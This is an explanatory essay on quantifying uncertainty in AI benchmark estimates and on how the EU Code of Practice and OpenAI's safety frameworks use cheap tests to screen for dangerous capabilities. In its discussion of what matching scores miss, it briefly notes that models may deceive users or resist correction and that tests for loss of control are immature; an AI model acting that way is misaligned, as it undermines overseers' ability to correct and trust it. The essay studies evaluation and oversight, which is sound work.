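Adding test items reduces only the sampling errors in the anchor and the gap. An infinitely long maths exam would measure a model's maths ability perfectly and still leave its triage ability uncertain. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar limit for rankings of AI agents. It divides the variation in agents' results into parts that depend on the model, the task, the benchmark, the harness and their combinations. In its formula, adding tasks shrinks only the parts that involve individual tasks. The variation due to a model's particular strength on one benchmark, or with one harness, remains however many tasks the model attempts.

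Hardy and colleagues used a main dataset of nine benchmarks, with only two or three harnesses each. They gave each benchmark a score from 0 to 1 for how reliably it ranks the underlying models, where 1 means the ranking has no error. Even adding infinitely many tasks of the same kind would raise this score by at most about 0.10.

### The interval, step by step

Suppose the older model's 40% comes from 100 items, and each model attempted 200 items on the related benchmark. For a success rate p measured on n independent items, the sampling variance of the log-odds (the square of its standard deviation) is approximately

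variance = 1 / (n × p × (1 − p))

The variance of the anchor is 1 / (100 × 0.4 × 0.6) = 0.042. On the related benchmark, the variance is 1 / (200 × 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.021 for the older model and 1 / (200 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.031 for the newer one. The variance of the gap between them is the sum of those two, or 0.052.

The analyst also assumes a slope of exactly 1, equal elicitation and a task-specific spread of 0.5, which has a variance of 0.5² = 0.25. Independent errors combine by adding their variances:

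| Source of error | Variance | Standard deviation | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor result | 0.042 | 0.20 | More target items for the older model |
| Family gap | 0.052 | 0.23 | More items on the related benchmark |
| Slope | 0 (assumed) | 0 | Results for more pairs of models |
| Departure on this task | 0.250 | 0.50 | More related benchmarks, or a direct test |
| Elicitation | 0 (assumed) | 0 | Testing both models with the same setup |
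| Total | 0.344 | 0.59 | |

The estimate of 64% has log-odds of 0.575. A normal distribution has 90% of its values within 1.645 standard deviations of the centre, so the interval is

0.575 ± 1.645 × 0.586 = −0.39 to 1.54

Converted back to percentages, the interval runs from about 40% to 82%. Its lower end is almost the same as the older model's score, so it barely excludes the possibility of no improvement.

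A more direct check is to calculate an interval for the improvement itself. The anchor's error cancels because it affects the starting point and the estimate equally, which leaves a standard deviation of √(0.052 + 0.25) = 0.55. The improvement is then 0.98 ± 0.90 in log-odds, or between 0.08 and 1.89, a range that just excludes zero.

The two zeros in the table are optimistic. If the slope probably lies between 0.5 and 1.5, its standard deviation is about 0.3. Multiplying this by the gap of 0.98 gives an additional error of about 0.3 in log-odds, which widens the interval to about 38% to 84%. If an unknown difference in elicitation adds another error of the same size, the interval widens to about 35% to 85%. If the analyst knows that the newer model had the better harness, she should lower the estimate as well as widen the interval, because the estimate is more likely to be too high than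 too low.

She also has to avoid counting an error twice. If she measured the task-specific spread from past estimates that used a slope of 1, the spread already includes the errors from wrong slopes.

### Better ways to narrow the interval

With infinitely many items on both tests, the original interval would still run from 44% to 80%, because almost three-quarters of the total variance comes from the task-specific spread, which extra items can't reduce.

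Using more related benchmarks would help more than adding items. Suppose half of the 0.25 variance comes from peculiarities of the related benchmark and half from peculiarities of the target task. Averaging the gaps from four related benchmarks with 200 items each would cut the first half to a quarter of its size and reduce the sampling error of the gap, but it would leave the second half unchanged. If the average gap stayed at 0.98, the interval would be about 46% to 79%, slightly narrower than with infinitely many items on the original two tests.

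The projections by Hardy and colleagues are consistent with this. Spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability of model rankings across varied agent tasks from about 0.44 to 0.75.

### Estimating the task-specific spread

The best evidence for the spread comes from back-tests. For each past pair of models, the analyst records the error in log-odds. The spread is roughly

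√(average squared error − average sampling variance)

The two back-tests of the family adjustment give a rough idea of the uncertainty. The estimate for Astra on AutomationBench, based on Terminal-Bench 4.0, was too low by 0.32. The estimate for Mythos 5 on SWE-bench Pro, based on SWE-bench Verified, was too high by 0.41. These errors suggest a spread somewhat below 0.5, but two cases are weak evidence, and both used related benchmarks that were fairly similar to the target.

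Less similar benchmarks gave much larger errors. Across the six related benchmarks tried for AutomationBench, the typical error was about 0.9. All six estimates had the same target, so they aren't independent. Even six independent back-tests would leave a lot of doubt, because if they gave a spread of 0.5, the 90% interval for the true spread would be about 0.35 to 0.96.

A fuller statistical model can estimate the errors from a large collection of scores. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) does this for 285 models from 170 families, with a method similar to Sloth, which gives each family its own efficiency. To calculate an interval for an untested model, a computer draws plausible values for the formula's parameters and the family's abilities, then draws a score from the distribution those values imply. It repeats this many times, and the middle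 90% of the scores form a 90% interval. But like Sloth, this method can't be applied directly to most leading models.

### The chance of crossing a threshold

Sometimes an analyst needs to know whether a model crosses a line, and the exact score matters less. Suppose the target task tests a dangerous ability, and a developer would add a costly safeguard if the newer model's true score were above 80%. The log-odds of 80% are 1.386, so the line is

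(1.386 − 0.575) / 0.586 = 1.38

standard deviations above the estimate. A normal distribution has about 8% of its values beyond that point.

If the task-specific spread is 0.2 instead of 0.5, the total standard deviation falls to √(0.042 + 0.052 + 0.04) = 0.37. The line is then 2.2 standard deviations away, and the chance of crossing it is about 1%. The estimate of 64% and the test results are unchanged.

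To choose between adding the safeguard and leaving it out, the developer compares the expected costs. Let an unneeded safeguard cost 1 unit and missing a dangerous ability cost 50. If p is the chance that the model crosses the line, leaving the safeguard out has an expected cost of 50p, and adding it has an expected cost of 1 − p. Adding it is cheaper when

50p > 1 − p, or p > 1/51, which is about 2%

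| Task-specific spread | 90% interval | Chance of a score above 80% | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 49% to 76% | 1.3% | No safeguard |
| 0.5 | 40% to 82% | 8.3% | Safeguard |
| 0.9 | 27% to 89% | 20% | Safeguard |

The decision changes at a spread of about 0.25, and few analysts could say with confidence whether the true spread is above or below that. The decision therefore depends on the least-known number in the calculation. The 1.3% also assumes that errors follow a normal distribution. If large errors are more common than that, the true figure is higher and could easily be above 2%.

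### What a small direct test adds

Suppose someone runs the newer model on 50 random items from the target task, and it gets 32 right, or 64%. The standard error is √(0.64 × 0.36 / 50) = 6.8 points, so the 90% interval is about plus or minus 11 points. The indirect estimate's interval was about twice as wide, even though it used 500 scored answers. A direct test of about 13 items would have been as precise.

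The direct test requires no assumption about a slope or a task-specific spread. Zhang and colleagues found that its accuracy doesn't depend on how closely the new model resembles earlier ones.

The analyst doesn't have to discard the indirect estimate. She can average the two results in log-odds, weighting each by 1 divided by its variance:

combined log-odds = (estimate / V₁ + test result / V₂) / (1 / V₁ + 1 / V₂)

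The variance of the combined result is 1 / (1/V₁ + 1/V₂), where V₁ = 0.344 is the variance of the estimate and V₂ = 1 / (50 × 0.64 × 0.36) = 0.087 is the variance of the test result. The test therefore gets 80% of the weight and the estimate gets 20%. Both are 64%, so the combined figure is also 64%, with an interval of about 54% to 73%. Adding the indirect estimate narrows the test's interval by only about one percentage point on each side.

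If the model had scored 80% on the 50 items, the test would have received 73% of the weight and the combined figure would have been 76%. The indirect estimate lowers the result because a score as high as 80% was unlikely beforehand. This adjustment is reasonable if the analyst trusts the estimate's stated uncertainty, but it is too large if she chose too small a spread.

The 50 items have only a small effect on the interval, but they matter much more for the safeguard decision. With a test result of 64%, the chance that the true score is above 80% falls to about 0.1% for a spread of 0.5, and even lower for a spread of 0.2, so the two assumptions no longer lead to opposite decisions.

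### Small tests need careful error bars

The usual formula for a standard error works poorly on small tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports simulations in which 95% intervals based on a normal distribution contained the true success rate only 92.5% of the time with 100 items, and less often with fewer. The formula also gives a standard error of zero for a model that gets all 50 items right on a test, even though the model could still fail on other items.

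They recommend the Wilson interval, which standard statistical software can calculate, or a Bayesian interval. The Bayesian version starts by treating all success rates as equally likely. After s successes in n items, the success rate has a Beta(1 + s, 1 + n − s) distribution, and the interval is the middle 90% of that distribution. For 32 successes out of 50, the 90% Wilson interval is 52% to 74%, close to the usual formula's result. For 50 out of 50, it is 95% to 100%.

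All these formulas assume that the items are independent. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured what happens when they aren't, using grade-school maths problems made by changing the details of a template. When a small maths model attempted 100 problems from 100 templates, its score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across random sets of problems. With ten variants of each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, but ordinary 95% intervals stayed the same width, so they contained the true score only about half the time.

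A simple version of the correction multiplies the sampling variance by the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of items from each source, and ρ is the correlation between results on items from the same source. Suppose a hospital writes 50 test cases from ten patients' records, five per patient, and ρ is 0.5. The design effect is 3, so the 50 cases are as informative as about 17 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from 11 points to 19.

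The same problem affects the clinic manager's anchor result. GPT-4o's 64.7% comes from ten scenarios with 60 attempts each. For those ten scenarios alone, the 600 attempts give a standard error of about 2 points. For triage more generally, the standard error is about 11 points if attempts at the same scenario have a correlation of 0.5, and more attempts at the same scenarios would hardly reduce it.

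The correlation can be much lower. On SWE-bench Verified, where the tasks come from 12 software projects, differences between projects accounted for about 3% of the variation in a typical system's results. Taking 40 tasks from two projects instead of at random raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points. Qiu used the published results of ten systems to predict the typical increase for 119 others to within 3%. A hospital could similarly use an older model's results to estimate ρ before deciding how many patients' records to use.

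### Intervals from past errors

Conformal prediction is a way to build an interval without assuming a normal distribution. It uses the errors of past predictions, and the simplest version has three steps:

1. Predict scores that are already known, without using them, and record the size of each error.
2. Sort the errors and choose a cutoff that covers the desired share of them.
3. Add and subtract that cutoff from the new estimate.

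With 19 past errors, the cutoff for a 90% interval is the 18th smallest. If the new error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking, it has an 18 in 20 chance of being no larger than the cutoff. The procedure guarantees only this probability. The guarantee holds even if the prediction method is poor, although a poor method will produce wide intervals. With fewer than nine past errors, the procedure can't give a finite 90% interval.

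The intervals around BenchPress's estimates are a version of this. Zeng and Papailiopoulos first divide each error by its predicted size, so that harder cases get wider intervals. Raising the coverage from 90% to 95% widened the intervals from 27 points to 35. Their 80% intervals contained almost exactly 80% of the hidden scores for every number of known scores per benchmark they tested.

The guarantee depends on *exchangeability*, which means that every ordering of the past cases and the new one is equally likely. Randomly hidden scores from one table come close to satisfying this, but scores from a new model stronger than every model in the table do not. If errors are normally distributed and twice as large for such models, a nominal 90% interval will contain the true score only about 59% of the time.

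A change in settings can break exchangeability even when the model and questions stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) used conformal prediction to choose sets of possible answers to multiple-choice questions. Each set was meant to contain the right answer 90% of the time. Across eight small models on MMLU-Pro, the actual rate, called coverage, was 90.2% when the settings matched those used to choose the cutoff for including an answer. When the numerical precision or the randomness of the model's output differed, average coverage fell to 63.9%, and the worst case was 50.8%. Other combinations of models, tests and settings lost little coverage or exceeded the target. These figures are for predictions of individual answers and don't carry over to benchmark scores, but the guarantee fails for the same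 reason.

As a cautious remedy, they also calculated a separate cutoff for each setting and used the largest. This restores the guarantee for every setting included, but it makes the sets wider. Someone estimating benchmark scores could do the same for different kinds of models, such as those with and without a reasoning mode, but not for a kind of model that doesn't exist yet.

A more practical precaution is to collect past errors by predicting each model's score only from models released before it, since the analyst faces a similar situation with the new model. This still offers no guarantee for the next model. Even under exchangeability, the 90% coverage is an average over all cases, so intervals could contain the true score 95% of the time for familiar models and much less often for unusual ones.

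### Ranking models with very small tests

Someone choosing between two models may only need to know which is better. In *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) used the results of hundreds of models on four large benchmarks to study when a very small test ranks two models correctly. They selected between 10 and 1,000 items from each benchmark, either at random or with methods designed to find informative items. For each selection, they measured how far apart two models' full benchmark scores had to be for the small test to rank them correctly at least 80% of the time.

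With ten random items from MMLU, the models had to be 20 points apart. The selection method tinyBenchmarks reduced this gap to 12.5 points. With Anchor Points, the best method, the gap had to be only 3 points on MMLU, but 6 on BIG-Bench Hard and 6.5 on the science test GPQA. On BIG-Bench Hard, the gap required with tinyBenchmarks fell from 16 points with ten items to 4 with 100 and 1 with 1,000.

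On the three larger benchmarks, random selection did about as well as the special methods with about 250 items or more, and all the methods could rank models 2 points apart. Anchor Points' advantage on smaller tests may also be weaker for new models, because Yauney and colleagues chose the items using results from models about as strong as the ones they ranked.

Models with similar scores are much harder to rank. Among 32 instruction-tuned models with 8 billion parameters, about half of all pairs were within 5 points of each other on MMLU-Pro. A test of 25 items couldn't reliably rank those pairs, whichever method selected the items. Even with 1,000 items, most methods couldn't reliably rank models less than 2 points apart, which made up 21% of the pairs.

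Giving two models the same items makes the comparison between them more reliable, because an unusually easy set raises both scores. Suppose the models have true scores of 64% and 74%. If each takes its own random set of 50 items, the better model will come out ahead about 86% of the time. If they take the same 50 items and tend to succeed and fail together, so that exactly one is right on 20% of items, the better model will come out ahead about 95% of the time. An analyst comparing two models with a budget for 100 answers should therefore give both the same 50 items.

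## Can an estimate replace a test when an error is costly?

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose most advanced models pose "systemic risks", such as serious threats to public health or security. A company can meet these duties by following a voluntary code, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues), which the European Commission published in July 2025. Under the code, before a company releases such a model, it must look for the risks, test the model, decide whether the risks are acceptable and add safeguards if they aren't. It must always cover four risks: weapons such as biological or nuclear ones, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control over the model.

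Independent outside experts normally have to test the model too. The code suggests giving them at least 20 working days for most risks. But a company can skip the outside tests if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The comparison is separate for each risk, so a model might be exempt from outside tests for cyberattack risks but not for biological weapons risks.

### The conditions for testing less

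The reference model has to meet three conditions:

1. It was on the market before the code's safety chapter came out, or it has been through the full assessment with an acceptable result and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
2. The company knows enough about its design, abilities and safeguards. The code assumes this for the company's own models, and for any other model if the company has everything a full assessment would require, including the model's parameters.
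3. There are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

The new model then has to meet three more:

1. After looking for risks, the company foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on any relevant lightweight benchmark, within a "negligible margin of error". The company may disregard a small increase in capabilities that doesn't materially raise the risk.
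3. The company knows of no difference in design, abilities, behaviour, tools or safeguards that is likely to raise the risk materially, and has no other reason to think the risk is higher.

The company must also leave a wide enough safety margin for measurement errors and for gaps in what it knows about the reference model.

If the new model qualifies, the company doesn't have to arrange outside tests for that risk before release or give outside researchers free access to study it afterwards. If the model qualifies on every risk, the company can also skip the usual six-monthly update of its report to the AI Office. It still has to look for risks, run the benchmarks and justify the comparison to the AI Office. The code doesn't list the company's own tests among the exemptions.

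This is a more cautious use of benchmarks than estimating the new model's score in the full tests, because the company only has to find out whether cheap tests show the model to be any stronger than one already judged acceptable. A new flagship model will usually fail that comparison. On the version of ExploitBench with recent software flaws, GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 5.5%, so OpenAI could hardly use Sol as Astra's reference model for cyberattacks. The rule therefore mostly avoids extrapolating to stronger models, where estimates have been least reliable.

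### How close do the scores have to be?

The code doesn't define a "negligible" margin of error, and on a short benchmark the real margin is large. Suppose two models each score about 60% on 200 questions. If their results are independent, the gap between them has a standard error of

√(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 200) = 4.9 points

A company could accept the new model unless its estimated lead is more than 8 points. An equally capable model would pass 95% of the time, but a model that is really 8 points better would also pass half the time. If the company instead required the new model's estimate to trail by at least 8 points, the better model would almost never pass, but an equally capable one would pass only 5% of the time.

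More questions would shrink the margin, but cutting it from 8 points to 2 would take about 3,250 questions. If a company uses several benchmarks with no margin, an equally capable model is likely to score higher on at least one by chance. With five independent benchmarks and an even chance of scoring higher on each, the probability is 31 in 32. A company that wants to use the exemption properly therefore needs large benchmarks, or at least the same questions for both models.

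### What matching scores can miss

The choice of benchmarks matters even more than their length. From GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, the score rose by 0.4 points on LifeSciBench but by 42.2 points on Terminal-Bench Science. A company that considered only LifeSciBench relevant to biological risk could call the increase minor. Under the code, every relevant benchmark counts, but the company initially decides which ones are relevant.

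Two models can also match on one skill and differ on another. Claude Opus 5 was about as good as Mythos 5 at finding software vulnerabilities, but much worse at exploiting them. If Opus 5 were the reference model, a benchmark on finding vulnerabilities would make Mythos 5 look no more dangerous than Opus 5. A benchmark also can't distinguish two models that both get perfect scores, as Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview did on Cybench. The code requires benchmarks that are "at least state-of-the-art", which should rule out a test that leading models have already mastered.

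Capability benchmarks don't measure how a model tends to behave, such as whether it deceives its users or resists correction. The company has to consider differences in behavior separately, but only those it knows about or has reason to suspect. Outside testers might discover others, but under the exemption the company doesn't have to involve them.

A model's risk can also change after its release. Under the code, a company may have to update its risk report after further training, new tools or more computing power at the time of use. If it makes such a change deliberately, it has to finish the new assessment before releasing the change. Changing the harness alone can change a model's score a lot, as it did for Astra on ARC-AGI-3. Matching scores from a basic setup would therefore be weak evidence of how two models compare when customers use them with different tools.

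### Is the exemption a good idea?

The main argument for the exemption is that testing every model equally would waste effort. Campos (2025), in *The EU Code of Practice*, gives the example of a developer that trains large, medium and small models together, like Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. If the developer shows that Opus is safe and puts similar safeguards on Sonnet and Haiku, it can concentrate its testing on Opus. Campos, who founded the risk-management organisation SaferAI, expects the smaller models to need very little extra work.

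Good testers are scarce, and the number of models may grow quickly. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. In a statement included in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the rules cite estimates that hundreds of models will exceed that threshold within a few years. They wrote the rules assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow them.

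The case against the exemption is that it relies heavily on the company's own judgement. The company decides which increases are "minor" and which new dangers are foreseeable, and it has a commercial interest in finding that the model qualifies. The AI Office receives the justification, but if the model qualifies, the company doesn't have to publish even a summary of its risk report.

The reference model may not have had a full assessment either, if it was on the market before the code's safety chapter came out. This matters less as models improve, because fewer new models will score as low as the older ones. The code also seems to prevent drift, in which each model is slightly stronger than the last and serves as the reference for the next. A model released after the chapter can become a reference only once it has completed the full assessment.

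If a reference model later turns out not to be safe enough, the company has up to six months to find another reference model or complete the tests it skipped. That is a long time to keep a model in use after the main argument for its safety has failed, given that OpenAI went from GPT-5.3 Instant to GPT-5.5 Instant in about two months.

The exemption makes most sense for a smaller model released alongside a fully tested one, if both have the same kind of training and the same safeguards. It is much harder to justify for a model with a new training method or new tools, even if it scores no higher on benchmarks.

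### A cheap screen for every model

The Commission's Joint Research Centre has published a proposal for using cheap tests at an earlier stage, to help decide which models pose systemic risks. In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, Vanschoren (2025) argues that general ability is an incomplete guide to danger, because a model that trails the leaders on general tests could still help someone carry out a cyberattack. The proposal therefore combines two triggers, high general capability and harmful behaviour on safety benchmarks. It is an outside expert's study, not the Commission's position, and it refers to the third draft of the code, not the final version.

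Safety benchmarks such as AI Luminate directly test how well a model resists prompts designed to draw out dangerous or illegal answers. AI Luminate keeps some of its prompts private so that developers can't train on them. Vanschoren reports that many models fail more than 10% of the time.

The proposed testing has two stages. In the first, every general-purpose model takes inexpensive capability tests, chosen using observational scaling laws like those of Ruan and colleagues. It also takes quick tests for manipulation and loss of control, perhaps in conversations with simulated users. A model that scores below a set threshold and shows no warning signs usually needs no further safety benchmarks. In the second stage, the other models take more demanding tests for particular risks, as do models intended for sensitive uses such as medical diagnosis, whatever their scores.

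The first stage is the weak point because it depends on quick tests for manipulation and loss of control, and Vanschoren says testing for both is at an early stage. The study's only example for loss of control is METR's time horizon, which doesn't measure whether a model would resist human control. Vanschoren also warns that fixed benchmarks can miss unforeseen behaviour and that skilled attackers may get around them, so people still need to probe models for weaknesses and monitor them after release.

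A model wrongly cleared at the first stage may never take the tests that would reveal the mistake, so the threshold has to leave room for error. Suppose a model is dangerous if its true score on some task is above 80%, and a regulator will accept at most a 2% chance of clearing a dangerous model. In the earlier invented example, the estimate had a standard deviation of 0.586 in log-odds. On that basis, the highest estimate the regulator could safely clear is

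1.386 − 2.05 × 0.586 = 0.18 in log-odds, or about 55%

A model with an estimated score of 60% would have to take the full tests, although it is probably well below the danger line. If the regulator also tested the model on 50 items from the task, the uncertainty would fall by more than half and the cutoff would rise to about 70%. With a small direct test, the regulator could therefore exempt more models from the full tests without clearing a larger number of dangerous ones.

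The code sets a similar standard for how cautious a company should be when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. The safety margin has to allow for several kinds of uncertainty, such as the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". Back-tests would be an obvious way to measure that accuracy.

### When OpenAI assumes that a model is dangerous

OpenAI also uses tests that it can run at scale as a first screen. Its *Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 policy on severe risks, gives more frequent releases as a reason for having such tests. According to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the company planned to supplement them with rigorous but less frequent "deep dives".

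Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with EU and Californian rules, every covered model takes the scalable tests before release. These tests measure proxies for a dangerous ability, and OpenAI decides beforehand what score would suggest that a model may have reached a risk threshold. A high score doesn't prove that the model has reached the threshold, though a low score can help rule it out. OpenAI also considers stronger evidence, such as attempts by human experts to misuse the model and expensive tests by outside organisations.

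The framework lists "insights from other deployed models" among the evidence for a risk assessment, so older results can inform it, but they don't replace the new model's own scalable tests. The framework has no section on when results from an older model's expensive tests can replace new ones. By contrast, METR's (2025) sample safety framework for developers includes a section on similarly safe or safer models.

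OpenAI treats any single measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound, because better prompts and software may later draw out more. In some cases, such as its "High" ratings for biology in 2025, it has treated a model as having crossed a threshold without direct evidence, because it couldn't rule out that the model had. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines High as an ability that could amplify existing routes to severe harm. A High rating requires safeguards.

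In August 2026, OpenAI applied the same reasoning to the Critical level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that several days of internal tests and expert advice could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which the company had not yet released. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that this was a preliminary assessment, not a formal classification. OpenAI nevertheless paused any work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. It also planned to have government agencies and independent safety organisations test the model's cyber abilities before release. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical level.

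OpenAI acted on incomplete evidence but continued testing, while the EU exemption allows a company to test less on the basis of incomplete evidence. Missing a dangerous ability can be far worse than adding an unneeded safeguard, so an uncertain estimate can be good enough to justify adding protection but far too weak to justify removing a test. In the earlier safeguard example, about a 2% chance of danger was enough to justify the safeguard.

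Precaution also has drawbacks. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, many research projects related to Astra or cybersecurity were still on hold later in August until they could meet the tougher security standard. And if a developer rates a model as dangerous as a precaution but never measures how dangerous it is, the developer has no anchor result from which to estimate the next model's risk.

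By November 2026, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to employee use, and another before its public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company evaluates both the model and its safeguards at each stage. Passing the first review isn't enough for the next stage, where the model will have wider access and more opportunity to cause harm. OpenAI acknowledges that its new requirements slow releases.

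### A laboratory trial that is too slow to repeat

Some of the most important thresholds depend on what people can do with a model's help. OpenAI's governance framework has three risk levels for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the second level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered. The most direct safe way to study this is to give novices harmless laboratory work and see whether a model helps them.

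Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial of this kind with 153 novices in a biology laboratory, using models from mid-2025. They found no significant difference on their main measure. Adding the improvement in biology benchmarks since mid-2025 to that result doesn't give a sound estimate for a current model, for several reasons.

First, a trial can find "no significant difference" even when the model has an effect. Suppose a trial of this size splits its participants evenly, and half of those without a model succeed at some task. The 95% margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 16 percentage points. If the model raised the success rate by 10 points, the trial would find a significant difference only about a quarter of the time. The anchor is therefore a wide range of possible effects, from some harm to some benefit.

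An analyst also needs to know how much laboratory results improve as benchmark scores rise. Estimating this slope takes several trials with different models, and a single trial of mid-2025 models provides no information about it. The slope could be close to zero if novices fail mainly because they lack practice with the equipment. It could also be steep if the older models were almost able to guide someone through a whole procedure.

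In the invented example, suppose benchmark scores have since risen by 1 in log-odds and the slope could be anywhere from 0 to 1. If the old models reduced success by as much as the margin of error allows and the new model is no better (a slope of 0), the success rate with a model's help is 34%. If the old models increased success by as much as the margin allows and the whole benchmark gain carries over (a slope of 1), it is 84%. The success rate without a model is 50%, so the estimate can't show whether the new model helps.

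People may also use a newer model differently, because it might accept photographs of an experiment or detect that a novice has left out something important. They may also have had more practice with such tools than the participants in the original trial. A benchmark in which the model works alone doesn't measure any of this. In medicine, for example, Bean and colleagues found that people using a model chose the right course of action less often than the models did alone.

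One cheaper option would be to give a newer model the questions that novices asked in the original trial and have experts compare its answers with the old ones. This would show whether the advice had improved, but not whether novices could follow it. Novices would also probably have asked different follow-up questions after a better first answer. Until somebody runs a new trial, the benchmark gains are a reason to worry more about newer models, but they can't provide a success rate.

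### What the clinic could retest

Medical trials are also slow to repeat, and many are hard to use as anchors. Bin Tareaf and colleagues searched titles and abstracts, not full papers, for details that would identify the exact model, such as its version or the date of use. They found them in only half of the 58 randomised trials that named a model family, compared with 83.4% of studies that compared models. Some of the full papers may identify the model, but if a paper doesn't, nobody can look up that model's scores on related benchmarks or calculate a family gap.

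They suggest that researchers either commit to testing the newest model available when they register a trial and adapt as newer ones appear, or design the trial so that the model can be replaced. The second option would also help anyone making estimates, because each time researchers replaced only the model, they would learn how much a gain on benchmarks had changed the result for patients.

Only one part of the clinic manager's problem is easy to test, which is how well GPT-5.5 Instant chooses a course of action when it has the whole scenario. If she can obtain the ten scenarios, she can run each one 60 times, as Bean and colleagues did, and get a result with a standard error of about 2 points for those scenarios. In the GPT-6 Astra example, different related benchmarks gave estimates as far apart as 67% and 91%, and 600 answers would easily be enough to tell which was closer. She therefore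 has little reason to rely on an estimate for this part.

Testing how well patients do with the model's help is much more expensive. Suppose 44% of people now choose the right action and the clinic wants to know whether a new model raises this to 54%. The clinic would need about 390 people in each of two groups, with one case per person, to have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement. A good score on the ten scenarios would help the clinic decide whether such a trial is worth running, but it wouldn't show how patients would do.
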